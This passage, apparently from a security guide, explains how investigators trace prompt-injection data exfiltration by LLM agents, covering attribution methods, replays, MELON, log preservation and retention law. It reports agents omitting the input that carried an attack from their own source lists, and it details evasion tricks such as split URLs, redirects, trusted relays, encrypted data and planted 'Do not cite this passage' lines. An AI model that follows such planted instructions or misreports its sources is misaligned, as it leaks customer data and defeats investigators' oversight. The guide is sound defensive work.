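| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Supplied | 24 | 0 | 4 |
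| GPT-5.6 Luna | Withheld | 0 | 7 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Supplied | 21 | 0 | 5 |

Luna's other two answers with bindings were wrong in some other way.

Of the unsupported claims, 22 of Sonnet's 26 and 12 of Luna's 21 were correct according to the full record, which the researchers had and the reader did not. A test that checked only correctness would have given Sonnet a good score. But an investigator can't use unsupported claims, because nothing in the evidence distinguishes the correct guesses from the wrong ones.

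Asking a second model doesn't solve this. Without bindings, Sonnet and Luna gave the same unsupported but correct answer in 11 cases, so their agreement would have looked like confirmation. The readers could find the value. Sonnet named every record that contained it in all 64 cases, but still guessed at the citation.

The agent's explanation didn't help the readers find the value either. In an earlier comparison on the same cases, Luna listed the right records in 60 of 64 cases from the tool log alone and in 55 when it also had the explanation and citations. Sonnet's count went from 64 to 63. These differences are too small to show that explanations do harm, but they give no reason to expect a benefit.

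Replacing names such as `in-3` with random labels might have discouraged guessing. It reduced Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26. Supplying the bindings was the only change that clearly helped both readers, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. Averaged over the 13 tasks, it raised the share of justified answers by about 32 percentage points for Sonnet (95% interval 15 to 51) and 14 points for Luna (95% interval 0.3 to 30).

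#### The matching program

A simple program that matched strings and looked up bindings gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, whether or not it was given the bindings. A perfect score was expected, because the program applied the same rules that defined a justified answer. Without the bindings, 28 of its answers were "cannot tell". With them, it named a source in 24 cases, reported that no cited record contained the value in 22, and reported that the agent had left out its list of citations in 18.

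The comparison is still useful because both models made mistakes on a task that a few lines of code can do. Even with full bindings, each reader gave between 12 and 16 unjustified answers out of 64. A company should use the program for literal matches and bindings, and the model for questions that need interpretation, such as whether a sentence on a page is an instruction.

A matching program also can't follow instructions in the text it searches, unlike the models in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), a study of attacks that plant instructions in evidence.

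#### Limits of the test

The test used one simulated bank, and the researchers removed the bindings themselves, so it doesn't show how often real logs lack them. They selected the runs regardless of whether an attack had succeeded. Each reader answered once per condition with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and other models or settings might guess less. Yun and colleagues added Sonnet after seeing Luna's results. No human investigators took part.

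The questions were also narrow. A correct answer shows that a record contained the value and that the agent cited it, but not whether the user had authorised the action or whether the record influenced the agent.

#### Truncated logs

A model that reads logs can also make mistakes because part of the log is missing from its input. Ma, Wang and colleagues tested four models that judge whether a tool-call argument is correct. They put the correct value in a list of eight items returned by an earlier tool call, and gave the judges only the first 1,000 characters of the list. When the correct item was near the top, the judges scored between 0.92 and just under 1 on AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. When it was at the end, and so cut off, they scored between 0.40 and 0.49. They tended to score a visible wrong value above the missing correct one. Three of the judges also received the full history, and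 their scores rose to at least 0.98.

The judges were assessing whether a value was right rather than identifying its source, but an analyst who shortens long records to fit a model's input takes a similar risk. If the hidden instruction is at the bottom of the supplier's page, the cut may remove it, and the model may then attribute the request to another record that mentions a web address. The analyst should run the literal search on the full text first, then give the model the passages around each match.

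### When matching fails

#### URLs assembled from parts

An instruction can split the destination into several strings. R2 could contain an instruction to join "collect", "example" and "net" with dots, or it could contain half of the name, with the other half on a second page. In either case, $H(\text{collect.example.net},a)$ would be empty.

If the agent assembled the address from parts, the analyst can search for each part, but an ordinary word like "collect" will also match harmless invoices. A better method is to rank the earlier records by the longest piece of the host or path each one contains, then read the top few. If the agent used code to build the address, the tool log should contain that code and its output, so the analyst can search there too. If the parts are very short or common, the analyst may not be able to identify the source.

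#### Redirects

A web server can redirect a client to another address. Suppose R2 had contained an instruction to fetch a page on the supplier's own site, and that page redirected to collect.example.net. The proxy log would contain both requests, but the second address would not appear in any tool argument or in any content the model received, because the fetch tool followed the redirect automatically.

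The analyst should look for a request that the same machine made just before the unexplained one and that received a response code in the 300s, then run the procedure on that request. R2 supplied the address that the agent requested, and the server at that address redirected the agent to the second destination. A fetch tool that runs a full browser also produces unexplained requests without any redirect, because the browser automatically requests the images and scripts on a page.

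#### Trusted domains as relays

EchoLeak relayed data through a Microsoft Teams host. In a company that uses Teams, a search for that host would have matched many harmless documents. The useful address was in the query string, so the procedure should treat any web address inside a query value as another destination and search for it too.

Other relays have no second address to find. For example, an attacker can collect data through an account on a form service or file-sharing site that the company also uses. The host will then appear in dozens of records, and only the part of the path that identifies the attacker's form or folder is a useful search term. If the proxy logged only the host, the tool log is the only source for that part of the path.

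#### Encrypted and reworded data

If the agent encrypted the customer data before sending it, decoding the query value won't produce readable text. If the agent used a tool to encrypt the data, the tool's arguments will contain the original text, and the analyst can search them for R3's content. If the agent hashed the customer numbers instead, the analyst can't reverse the hashes but can hash every number in R3 the same way and compare the results with the query value. This comparison fails if the attacker mixed a secret value into the hash.

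Reworded content is harder to match. If the URL contained `biggest=swedish-steel`, the agent might have inferred that from R3 without copying any string from it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) allows a value to count as derived from a source even when the two don't match exactly. A person or model then has to judge whether the derivation is plausible, which makes the finding an interpretation.

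A company can also require the agent to report its sources when it calls a tool. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) adds fields to each tool in which the agent must state where every argument came from and how it arrived at the value. Its software removes these fields before the tool runs. The answers can point an investigator to a source that a literal search would miss, but a hijacked agent could name the wrong one. Where $H$ finds a match, the investigator can check the agent's answer against it.

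#### Clock error

If the proxy's clock runs three seconds slow, it records the request at 10:00:11, and the two-second window around that time misses the fetch call at 10:00:14. The window may still contain calls from other sessions, so the search can return a plausible but wrong match.

The analyst can estimate the error from requests that both logs clearly contain. For matched pairs $i$, the offset is

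$$\hat\delta=\operatorname{median}_i\left(t_i^{\text{proxy}}-t_i^{\text{tool}}\right)$$

In the accounts incident, the earlier fetch of the supplier's page provides one pair of timestamps. The tool log records the fetch at 10:00:06, and a proxy whose clock is three seconds slow would record it at 10:00:03. A network delay could distort a single pair, so the offset estimate should use many requests from the same hour. Clocks drift, so an offset measured a week later may not apply to the incident. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem in AgentSight because both of its event streams come from the same machine.

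#### A source stored in an earlier session

In the version of the incident where R2 also plants a note in the agent's memory, the agent sends customer data out again a week later. $H(\text{collect.example.net},a)$ then returns only the memory item, which correctly matches the search but isn't the original source of the address.

The investigator has to repeat the search from the action that wrote the note, using the trace identifier saved with it. In the earlier session, the search returns R2. The same applies to files that an agent writes and later reads. In a controlled test, Fan and colleagues turned off PACT's tracking of values across steps, and the share of attacks it stopped fell from 100% to 80% because PACT no longer treated outside text as such after it had passed through an intermediate tool call.

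The host is usually the best string to trace through an agent's memory. An agent may summarise a page in its own words, but the data won't reach the attacker unless the summary keeps the attacker's address exactly as it was.

#### No match at all

An empty result can mean that the model assembled or inferred the value, that the attacker disguised it, or that the record containing it is missing. *SherAgent* (2026), a study of automated attack investigation, identifies gaps in the logs as one of the main reasons investigations fail.

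If the search finds no match, the investigator should check the records for gaps before drawing a conclusion, for example by comparing token counts with the stored text. The investigator should then write in the case file that no source was found in the records searched, and list those records, so that another investigator can repeat the search if the missing text turns up.

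## Testing whether the retrieved content caused the request

In the accounts incident, the literal search finds collect.example.net in R2 and in no other record the agent read. R2 is the most likely cause of the request, but the match doesn't show what the agent would have done without the page's hidden instruction. An investigator can test that by rerunning the session with and without the instruction.

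### Why a match is not yet a cause

If the supplier's web address is in both the invoice file and a saved memory, the search returns both, and the agent could have taken the address from either. The agent might also have made the request without reading the address in any record. If R1 contained a line telling the reader to see the supplier's billing page, the request at 10:00:06 would match it, but an agent with a question about a supplier's invoices might well open the billing page without that line.

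A tool call alone doesn't show what led to it. *Same Action, Different Justification* compares pairs of runs that end in an identical tool call, where only one run reached it by an authorised path. Three commercial models judged the calls from the tool name, target and parameters alone. They could tell the two runs apart when those fields showed the user's intent. They scored near zero when the runs differed in how much authority the user had delegated, or in whether anyone could verify the chain of steps behind the call. When the difference was in verifiability, they usually erred by allowing the unauthorised action.

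An agent's explanation is evidence only of what it wrote, and it can omit the most important source. In a side experiment, Yun and colleagues delivered three kinds of attack text to banking agents in 54 runs, four of which ended in an incident. In all four, the agent listed the inputs behind its first harmful action but omitted the one that had carried the attack. Two of the four agents had cited that input earlier in the session, but an investigator who relied only on the list for the harmful action would have wrongly ruled it out.

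### Setting up a replay

A replay restores the saved session and lets the model choose its actions again. For the accounts incident, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Start from the third model call, the first with R2 in its context.
2. Restore the exact context, tool descriptions, settings and model version from the inference log.
3. Replace every tool with a dummy that records its arguments and returns the saved result. Block all network access, except a connection to the model provider if the model is hosted.
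4. Make a second copy of the session without the hidden instruction, and change nothing else.
5. Write down what will count as a repeat of the action.
6. Run both versions equally often, in alternating order.

The starting point matters because the instruction in R2 can affect later model calls through actions it has already caused the agent to take. By the fourth model call, the context contains the agent's request for the customer list and the list itself. If the investigator cleaned R2 only at that point, both would remain and could still affect the model.

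The investigator should remove only the hidden instruction from R2 and keep the rest of the page. Removing the whole page would also remove the supplier's genuine billing details, and the agent might change its plan because they are missing. Even a small deletion shortens the context and shifts the text after it, so it is useful to test a third version as a control, with harmless text of the same length replacing the instruction.

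Counting only requests to collect.example.net can make the test too easy. No other record contains that name, so the model could hardly produce it without R2, and the count will be close to zero in the clean version whatever else the agent does. The count does show that the destination came from R2, but to find out whether R2 caused the theft, the investigator should also count how often the agent reads the customer list, which it could do in either version. As a further check, the investigator can change the host in R2 to another invented name. If the agent's requests switch to the new name, the agent is taking the destination from R2.

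In a clean run, the agent may also request a document that the original agent never read, so the dummy tool will have no saved result to return. The investigator can supply the document as it stood at the time of the original run. If that isn't possible, the investigator should end the run there and count it separately, since nobody knows what the agent would have done next.

Yun and colleagues point out that a hosted model may not repeat its output exactly, even with a temperature of zero and a fixed seed. Lowering the temperature would also change the conditions under test, so the replay should use the original 0.2. If the provider has retired the model version, a replay on its successor shows only how the successor behaves.

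### Reading the result

Suppose the accounts agent contacts collect.example.net in 7 of 10 runs with the instruction and in 0 of 10 without it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of so uneven a split if the instruction made no difference. There are 7 repeats among 20 runs, and the chance that all 7 would fall in the same version is

$$p = 2\times\frac{\binom{10}{7}\binom{10}{0}}{\binom{20}{7}} = \frac{240}{77{,}520}\approx 0.003$$

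The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided by also counting the opposite split. The resulting p-value makes chance a poor explanation, but it is not the probability that R2 did not cause the request. The test also assumes that the two versions differ only in the hidden text.

The rates are uncertain after so few runs. The 95% interval is about 35% to 93% for the version with the instruction and 0% to 31% for the clean one. The test supports a large difference between the two versions, but it doesn't show that the agent would never have sent the data without R2.

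#### Rare behaviour

Failure to reproduce the request is weak evidence that the retrieved content didn't cause it if the agent obeys the instruction only occasionally. If the agent obeys with probability $q$ in each run, the chance of at least one repeat in $n$ runs is $1-(1-q)^n$. At a 10% rate, an investigator who does ten runs would miss the request more than a third of the time, and would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

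One repeat is also too few to show a difference between versions. With 60 runs of each, 5 repeats in one version and 0 in the other give a p-value of 0.057, while 6 and 0 give 0.027. If the request repeats in 10% of runs, 60 runs would produce 6 repeats on average.

Low rates like this are plausible. In the side experiment with 54 attacked runs, the three attack texts led to incidents in 0, 1 and 3 of their 18 runs. At the highest of those rates, an investigator would need 17 runs for a 95% chance of at least one repeat. A poisoned page can still do harm at a low rate. If 500 sessions read the page and one in ten follows its instructions, the attacker receives data from about 50 of them.

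#### A removal test that identified nothing

Yun and colleagues tried a removal test on their saved banking runs, but only one case was eligible. They ran it twice unchanged and twice with the suspect input removed, and the incident did not recur in any of the four runs. They concluded that the test had identified no effect of removal. This leaves open whether removal has an effect, because the incident did not recur even with the input left in.

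Two runs per version were too few to establish whether the retrieved content caused the request. Even if the request had repeated in both runs of one version and neither run of the other, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.33. Getting below 0.05 takes at least four runs per version, and with four, the request must repeat in every run of one version and none of the other. If the request repeats in neither of two unchanged runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true repeat rate still extends to 84%.

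### Scoring the context by influence

Before running a replay, the investigator needs to identify a suspicious passage to test. If the literal search finds no match, or finds a dozen, the investigator can use a context attribution method to rank passages by how much each contributed to a given output.

The simplest such method, called leave-one-out, is a small removal test. For an instruction $I$, a context $T$ and an output $O$, the score of passage $T_i$ is the fall in the model's probability of producing that output when the passage is gone:

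$$s_i = p(O \mid I, T) - p(O \mid I, T\setminus T_i)$$

Leave-one-out fails when several passages could each produce the output alone. If the attacker had put the same instruction in R2 and in a second page, removing either would change little, and both would get low scores. In a replay, an investigator who removes only one copy and sees the request again could wrongly rule out that page, so all copies have to be removed together.

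The opposite approach tests each passage without the rest of the context. It finds duplicate instructions easily but misses an attack split across two passages, such as one page that defines "the verification address" and another that tells the agent to send data there.

#### TracLLM

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, handle both situations by testing passages in combination. Their method takes the instruction, the output and a context cut into passages, here of 100 words each. It then searches for the $K$ most influential passages, usually five:

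1. Divide the passages into groups, until there are more than $K$ groups.
2. Score each group by how much it raises the probability of the output when added to different combinations of the others.
3. Keep the $K$ best groups, discard the rest and split each remaining group in half.
4. Repeat until each group is a single passage.

The scores in the second step are estimates of Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among its contributors. In the two-part attack, each page adds little alone but a lot when the other is present. Averaging over all combinations would understate this effect, so TracLLM averages only the highest 20% of the increases. It also runs the search with the two simpler methods and keeps each passage's highest score.

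The researchers prove that the search with Shapley values finds every responsible passage in two idealised cases: when the output requires every passage in a set, and when any one of them is enough. The proof also requires $K$ to be at least the size of the set. An investigator rarely knows the set's size beforehand, but can remove the top passages, check whether the output changes, and run the search again if it does not.

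#### AttnTrace

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the repeated probability tests by reading the model's attention weights. The model computes these numbers while processing text, and they indicate how strongly each token (a word or word fragment) draws on earlier ones.

A plain average of these weights works less well, because most of the useful signal is in a few tokens of a passage, such as full stops. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest-weighted tokens in each passage. Attention also spreads out when several passages push towards the same output, so the method draws 30 random samples, each with 40% of the passages, and scores the passages within each sample. The final score of passage $C_t$ is

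$$\alpha_t=\frac{1}{30}\sum_{b=1}^{30}\mathbb{I}(C_t\in\mathcal{C}^{(b)})\;e(\mathcal{C}^{(b)},C_t)$$

where $\mathcal{C}^{(b)}$ is the $b$-th sample, $e$ is the average over the five tokens, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the sample includes the passage and 0 otherwise. In a small sample, two copies of an instruction are less likely to occur together and share the attention.

#### How accurate they are

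The table gives results for one test, in which the researchers inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents averaging about 11,000 words. Each method selected five passages. For precision and recall, a passage counted as malicious if it contained any part of an inserted instruction.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cites its own sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.2 |
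| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 |

Some instructions ran across two passages, so more than five passages were often affected and recall could not reach 1. Testing each passage alone did as well as TracLLM here with about a hundredth of the computation, because each copy of the instruction was enough by itself to produce the output. In a two-part attack on GPT-4o-mini, testing each passage alone had a recall of only 0.14, compared with 0.95 for TracLLM.

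Asking the model for its sources takes little work, but an attacker can easily sabotage it. GPT-4o did much better than the small model in the table, and found 88% of planted false documents in one test. Adding "Do not cite this passage" to those documents reduced the figure to 50%.

Both methods always return $K$ passages, even when fewer are responsible. With a single injected instruction, TracLLM found the affected text 93% of the time, but only 24% of the passages it returned were malicious. In a harmless session, it would still return five passages. An investigator should treat the returned passages as candidates for a removal test.

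The researchers ran such tests themselves. With three copies of an instruction in each document, attacks on the small model succeeded 77% of the time. Removing the five passages that AttnTrace identified cut this to 1%, and removing those that TracLLM identified cut it to 3%. TracLLM also traced attacks on a healthcare agent's memory. The agent retrieved 50 memory records, three of which were malicious. Removing the five records that TracLLM identified reduced the main attack's success rate from 93% to zero.

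These results come mostly from attacks that make a model give a wrong answer, and mostly from an eight-billion-parameter model, so they are weaker evidence about a current agent's tool calls. Which output the investigator traces also matters more for an agent. If the investigator traces `call_04`, both R2 and R3 should rank highly, because R2 supplied the destination and R3 the data. Tracing `call_03`, the request to read the customer list, is more informative because R3 was not yet in the context.

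#### What access each method needs

TracLLM needs the probability the model assigns to an output. Many commercial services don't provide that for a chosen text, so for closed models TracLLM measures how much the words of a new output overlap with those of the original. AttnTrace needs the model's attention weights, which providers of closed models don't release. For those models, it can feed the saved context and output to an open model and use that model's attention weights instead.

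This substitution worked well in the tests. With Llama 3.1 8B as the stand-in, AttnTrace found 92% of the malicious passages behind outputs from GPT-5 and 88% for Claude Haiku 3.5. In another case, an instruction hidden in an 18,350-word research paper had led GPT-4o-mini to write a glowing review, and AttnTrace found the instruction in 36 seconds. But the attention weights come from the stand-in, and the original model may have processed the text differently. The ranking can identify a suspect passage, but the removal test should then use the original model.

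### Masked re-execution

Removing R2 tests whether the agent needed the page to act as it did. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the user's request instead. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the retrieved text was enough to prompt it.

MELON is a defence for live agents, but an investigator can apply the same steps to a saved session:

1. Replace the user's request with a neutral one, such as to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
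2. Put all the tool results so far into a single message and leave out the agent's earlier actions.
3. Run the model and save any tool calls it makes.
4. Compare the original agent's next tool call with all the saved ones, and raise an alert if any is similar enough.

MELON compares calls using a text-embedding model, which turns each call into a list of numbers so that their closeness in meaning can be measured. For some tools, it ignores details that are likely to vary, such as the text of an email, and compares only the recipients. MELON keeps the calls from earlier steps because the original agent may work on the user's task for a while before it follows the injected instructions, while the masked run has no other task and may follow them at once.

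At the third model call of the accounts incident, the model in the masked run would receive R1, R2 and the neutral request. If it then requested the customer list, the request would match `call_03`, although nobody in the masked run had mentioned invoices.

MELON needs no access to the model's internals but roughly doubles the number of model calls. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it reduced the average success rate of four attack styles from 16.06% to 0.24%. The share of user tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 69.08% to 58.78%, partly because MELON stops the whole session when it raises an alert.

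In sessions without an attack, it raised false alarms on 9 of 97 tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks rather than errors. They are still a problem for an investigator, because a match looks the same whether the user asked the agent to follow the instruction or an attacker planted it.

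The researchers also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed:

| Reason for the miss | Share |
|---|---|
| The attack worked through the agent's answer, with no tool call | 72.73% |
| The original agent reused results it already had, while the masked run requested them again | 15.15% |
| The agent made up information instead of calling the tool | 6.06% |
| The agent called a tool that did not exist | 6.06% |

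*MELON* proves that errors become exponentially rarer as the number of different neutral requests grows, assuming the requests produce independent errors. That assumption is doubtful when the same model reads the same retrieved text each time, so an investigator should not treat the results of several masked runs as independent evidence.

Because the neutral request invites the model to carry out instructions, a masked match shows only that the text can prompt the action. The original agent might have acted without it. For example, if a user asks for a payment and the bill also asks for it, the masked run may make the payment too. Removing the bill's request from a normal replay would show whether the agent pays anyway.

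### Changing only the source of a statement

An investigator can keep a statement's wording and change its apparent source instead of removing the statement. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this across 450 controlled tasks with several families of open models. It keeps the task, the statement, its position and the policy fixed, and changes only whether the statement's source is trusted or untrusted.

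The two versions led to different actions in 5.4% of the cases the researchers class as competing and 1.7% of those they class as supporting. In the other cases, the source made no difference to the action, either because the models followed both versions or because they ignored both, so the percentages are not attack success rates. They suggest that an investigator shouldn't assume an agent gave R2 less weight because its software had labelled the page as untrusted.

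The same preprint also tests what agents do when the valid evidence is weaker, and uses interactions between parts of the context to help locate an influence, but the researchers treat this as secondary to the controlled change of source. They decide separately for each tool and each argument which evidence may determine it. This is useful for investigations too, because an agent can choose the right tool for a permitted reason and still take an argument, such as the recipient, from a source that had no authority to set it.

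Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Why Behind the Action* that most earlier research looks for the step at which a failed run went wrong. That leaves out sessions with no visible failure. The accounts agent may have delivered a good summary while also taking a harmful action, so an investigator has to explain both.

### Wording the findings

A report should claim no more than its evidence supports. The table lists kinds of evidence, from a record that the content was present to the result of a removal test. A case may lack some of the kinds in between.

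| Wording | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The content was present in the session" | The exact text in the retrieved-context log | Whether it arrived before the action |
| "The content was in the context before the action" | Its position in the model calls | Whether it had anything to do with the action |
| "The content contained the address" | A literal or decoded match | Whether the agent took the address from there |
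| "The agent cited the content" | The saved citation and its binding | Whether the citation reflects what influenced the agent |
| "An attribution method ranked the passage among the most influential" | The method, the model it used and the full ranking | Whether the action would have changed without it |
| "The content prompted the same action without the user's request" | A masked run with a matching tool call | Whether the original agent needed the content |
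| "Removing the content stopped the action in replay" | The number of runs and repeats in both versions | Whether the original session followed the same course |

Replays can't prove what caused the original request, because no test can repeat that exact run with only one thing changed. For the accounts incident, a careful finding might be: "On the same model version, the agent contacted collect.example.net in 7 of 10 runs with the hidden instruction and in none of 10 without it. The instruction is the most likely cause of the request at 10:00:14." Adding "definitively" would claim more than the replays can show, and the defence could attack that claim.

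If neither version reproduces the request in replay, the report should state the number of runs and that the test could not detect an effect. It should not rule out R2 as the cause. If both versions reproduce the request at similar rates, the hidden instruction was probably not necessary, and the investigator should look for a second copy or another source.

Cause and authorisation also need separate sentences. Wang and colleagues observe in their survey of agent tracing that a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. If a user had asked the agent to pay a bill, removing the bill in a removal test would also stop the payment, even though nobody had attacked the agent.

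Each finding should identify which version of the evidence it is based on. If the company later recovers a missing binding or a fuller copy of R2, the investigator can then strengthen the wording without implying that an earlier guess was already established.

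## Preserving the evidence and finding other affected sessions

If a company switches the agent off in the first minutes of its response, it can destroy the original context and the exact text of the page, which are both needed for a replay. The security team should first copy the records most likely to disappear, then contain the agent, and then search for other sessions that the same page reached.

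### Copying before containing

CoSAI also says to make forensic copies before containment, because some containment steps delete evidence. For an agent with memory, its framework recommends resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which would erase the note that R2 plants in one version of the accounts incident.

| Record | What can destroy it | How to copy it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own logs | Scheduled deletion | Suspend deletion for the affected period |
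| Context of a running session | The process exits, or the agent shortens its history | Suspend the process and copy its memory |
| The agent's stored memory | A reset, or a later session that overwrites a note | Export the whole store with its write times |
| Search index | A scheduled rebuild | Take a snapshot |
| The supplier's page | An edit by the attacker or the supplier | Fetch it again from an isolated machine, with the agent's headers |
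| The provider's records | The end of the retention period | Ask the provider to preserve them |

The team should suspend log deletion first because this requires changing one setting and protects everything already logged. For each copy of the logs, the team should record its hash, who made it, and when, so that others can later check that nobody changed it.

The new copy of the supplier's page shows whether the page is still dangerous, but it does not replace the stored text of R2. If running the same extraction software on the new copy produces text with the same hash as R2, the hidden instruction is still there and the team should phone the supplier. The team should not visit collect.example.net, because the attacker can read that server's log and would learn of the investigation.

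If the agent is still sending data, the team shouldn't wait for the copies to finish before stopping the transfer. The team can block collect.example.net at the proxy, which changes nothing in the agent's memory or index. If the agent might switch to another host, the team can suspend its process, which stops all its activity and preserves the context.

### Containing the agent

To contain an attack, CoSAI recommends disabling tools and tightening permissions for an agent, and quarantining the data source for a system that searches documents. The accounts agent needs both, so the team could turn off `fetch_page`, remove access to the customer list and block the supplier's page. The team should move the planted note to a store that the agent can't read, rather than delete it.

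The framework also suggests a lower temperature for simple chat systems. That would do little here, since a model that usually follows an instruction may follow it more consistently when its output is less random. The case file needs the time of every change, because later sessions ran under different conditions.

### Searching for other affected sessions

Suppose the team discovers the accounts incident eight days later, after the planted note has taken effect. It could run these searches (the results shown are invented).

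| Search | Log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered text with R2's hash | Retrieved-context | 5 sessions |
| Wording of the hidden instruction | Retrieved-context | The same 5, and 2 that read the page after a price change |
| Requests to collect.example.net | Proxy and tool | 3 sessions, including 1 that never read the page |
| Memory entries that those 7 sessions wrote after reading the page | Memory store | 4 entries, 1 of which contains the host |
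| Sessions that retrieved that entry | Retrieved-context | 2 sessions, including the unexplained one |

The hash search is fast and has almost no false matches, but it missed two sessions because the price change altered the page's hash. The proxy search found a session that no search for the page could find, and the memory entry explains why. Altogether, nine sessions received the instruction or the note made from it, and three contacted the attacker's server.

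The team should repeat the search until it finds nothing new. Let $S_0$ be the sessions that received the page. If $W(S)$ is everything that sessions in $S$ wrote after they were exposed, and $R(W)$ is the set of sessions that later read any of it, then

$$S_{k+1}=S_k\cup R(W(S_k))$$

and the search ends when $S_{k+1}=S_k$. Memory entries, shared files and emails to other agents all belong in $W(S)$. In a company whose agents constantly edit shared documents, this set could grow to include nearly every session. The team can then limit $W(S)$ to items that contain the host or a reworded form of the instruction, and accept that it may miss some.

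The six sessions that did not contact collect.example.net still need to be checked. The agent may have ignored the instruction in all of them, or it may have sent data by email or to another host. Their tool logs should show which.

Older copies of the page help date the attack. If the agent fetched a clean copy on Monday and R2 on Thursday, someone added the instruction between those fetches, and the supplier knows which days of its server log to check.

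The searches also need to cover agents the company doesn't know about. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* (Levine, Lejeail and Mooney) describes how the monitoring company Datadog found LLM applications that contacted model providers directly and never used its gateway. A search of gateway logs would miss these applications, but a search of proxy logs for the attacker's host could still find their requests.

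#### Credentials within the agent's reach

The team should list every credential the agent could reach and separate those whose values the model could read from those that only its tools could use. If a password was in a file that the agent opened, the model could have leaked it in a web address, so the company should replace it. The accounts agent's software may also hold a storage key that never enters the model's context. An attacker who controls only the model can't copy that key but can misuse it through a tool, so the team should check the operations recorded in the storage system's log.

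An agent that runs commands removes this distinction, because a command can print any secret that its account can read. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious skill for Claude Code that ran a command to fetch a GitHub token and send it to the attacker while the software was still preparing the prompt. The model later refused to run the skill, but the token had already been sent. An investigator with only the inference log would see the refusal and could wrongly conclude that the attack had failed.

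Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) recommends replacing credentials in order of the damage they could do, starting with those that can publish code, control build systems, read shared secrets or create infrastructure. The team should then search for uses of the old credentials from unfamiliar machines. It should finish copying volatile records before replacing any credentials, since revoking a credential can end the sessions that depend on it.

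### How long to keep the records

If nobody had noticed the request for two months instead of eight days, whether the evidence still existed would depend on the company's retention rules. CoSAI advises setting these rules when designing the system. Provider records are a poor substitute because providers keep customers' prompts for limited periods and, under some contracts, don't store them at all.

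Suppose the company runs 10,000 sessions a day, each with 400 KB of distinct text and 10 KB of metadata. It keeps metadata for a year in every case below.

| Text kept | Storage after a year | If the team looks after 8 days | If the team looks after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions, for a year | About 1,500 GB | Text available | Text available |
| A random 10% of sessions, for a year | About 180 GB | 10% chance of text | 10% chance of text |
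| All sessions, for 30 days | About 160 GB | Text available | Metadata and hashes only |

Random sampling costs about as much as short full capture and is much worse for investigations. If three sessions sent data, the company would have only a 27% chance of having the text of at least one, and a 0.1% chance of having the text of all three. Sampling is suitable for measuring cost and speed, where any typical session will do.

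For most companies, the best default is to keep the full text of sessions for a short time and the metadata for longer, as long as the text is kept for longer than attacks usually take to detect. Software can keep the text longer for sessions that trigger an alert, and companies should suspend deletion of related sessions when they suspect an attack. System prompts made up 69% of input tokens in the traces behind a Datadog report that Levine and colleagues cite, so storing each version of a prompt only once could save much of the space.

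After the text expires, the company can still use a hash of the page to find sessions that received an identical copy, but it can't restore the page from the hash or search for the instruction's wording. The company would therefore miss the two sessions that read the page after the price changed. Hashing each paragraph separately would find them, because a new price elsewhere on the page doesn't change the hash of the paragraph with the instruction.

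#### Personal data

Levine and colleagues found email addresses and other personal data in both the prompts and the answers of Datadog's own agents. A full-text log is therefore another store of customer data that an attacker can steal. Restricting access, keeping logs for only a short time, and masking passwords before storage all reduce that risk. Masking customer data is harder to justify for the accounts agent, because the investigator needs that data to work out what the attacker took.

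Hashes can be personal data too, because anyone with the log could hash every possible customer number and find the one that matches. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret value, prevents this as long as the company stores the key separately from the log.

Privacy law may require the company to erase text that it has put in storage designed to prevent deletion. The company can encrypt each session's text with a separate key before storing it, then destroy the key when the text must be erased. The encrypted record remains, so the log has no gap, but nobody can read the text.

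#### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct duty to keep logs of AI systems. Under Articles 12, 19 and 26, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear. A high-risk system on the market before its date generally falls under the Act only if its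 design later changes significantly.

An agent that scores job applications, like the recruiter's system in David C's example, would probably count as high-risk, while one that summarises supplier invoices probably would not. For most systems, the Act doesn't specify whether logs must contain the text of prompts, so a company could meet its logging duty and still lack evidence of an injection.

Other laws already affect what the company keeps. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits how long it may hold personal data, but generally gives it 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator. CoSAI also lists reporting rules for critical infrastructure and finance, and breach laws in all 50 US states. It advises companies to consult lawyers. If the company can't decode the request to collect.example.net, it may have to assume the attacker took the whole customer list.

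### Protecting the logs from tampering

To keep a hijacked agent from editing its logs, the software should send each record straight to append-only storage, which blocks changes and deletions until a set date. The agent's machine needs a credential that can only add records, and someone other than the agent's administrator should control the storage.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. The software combines each record $r_i$ with the previous value in the chain:

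$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,r_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. Changing one record changes every later value. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log could also recalculate the chain, so the software should regularly send the latest value to a separate system. An attacker could still delete records added after the last saved value without being detected, and the chain doesn't show whether a record was accurate when it was written.

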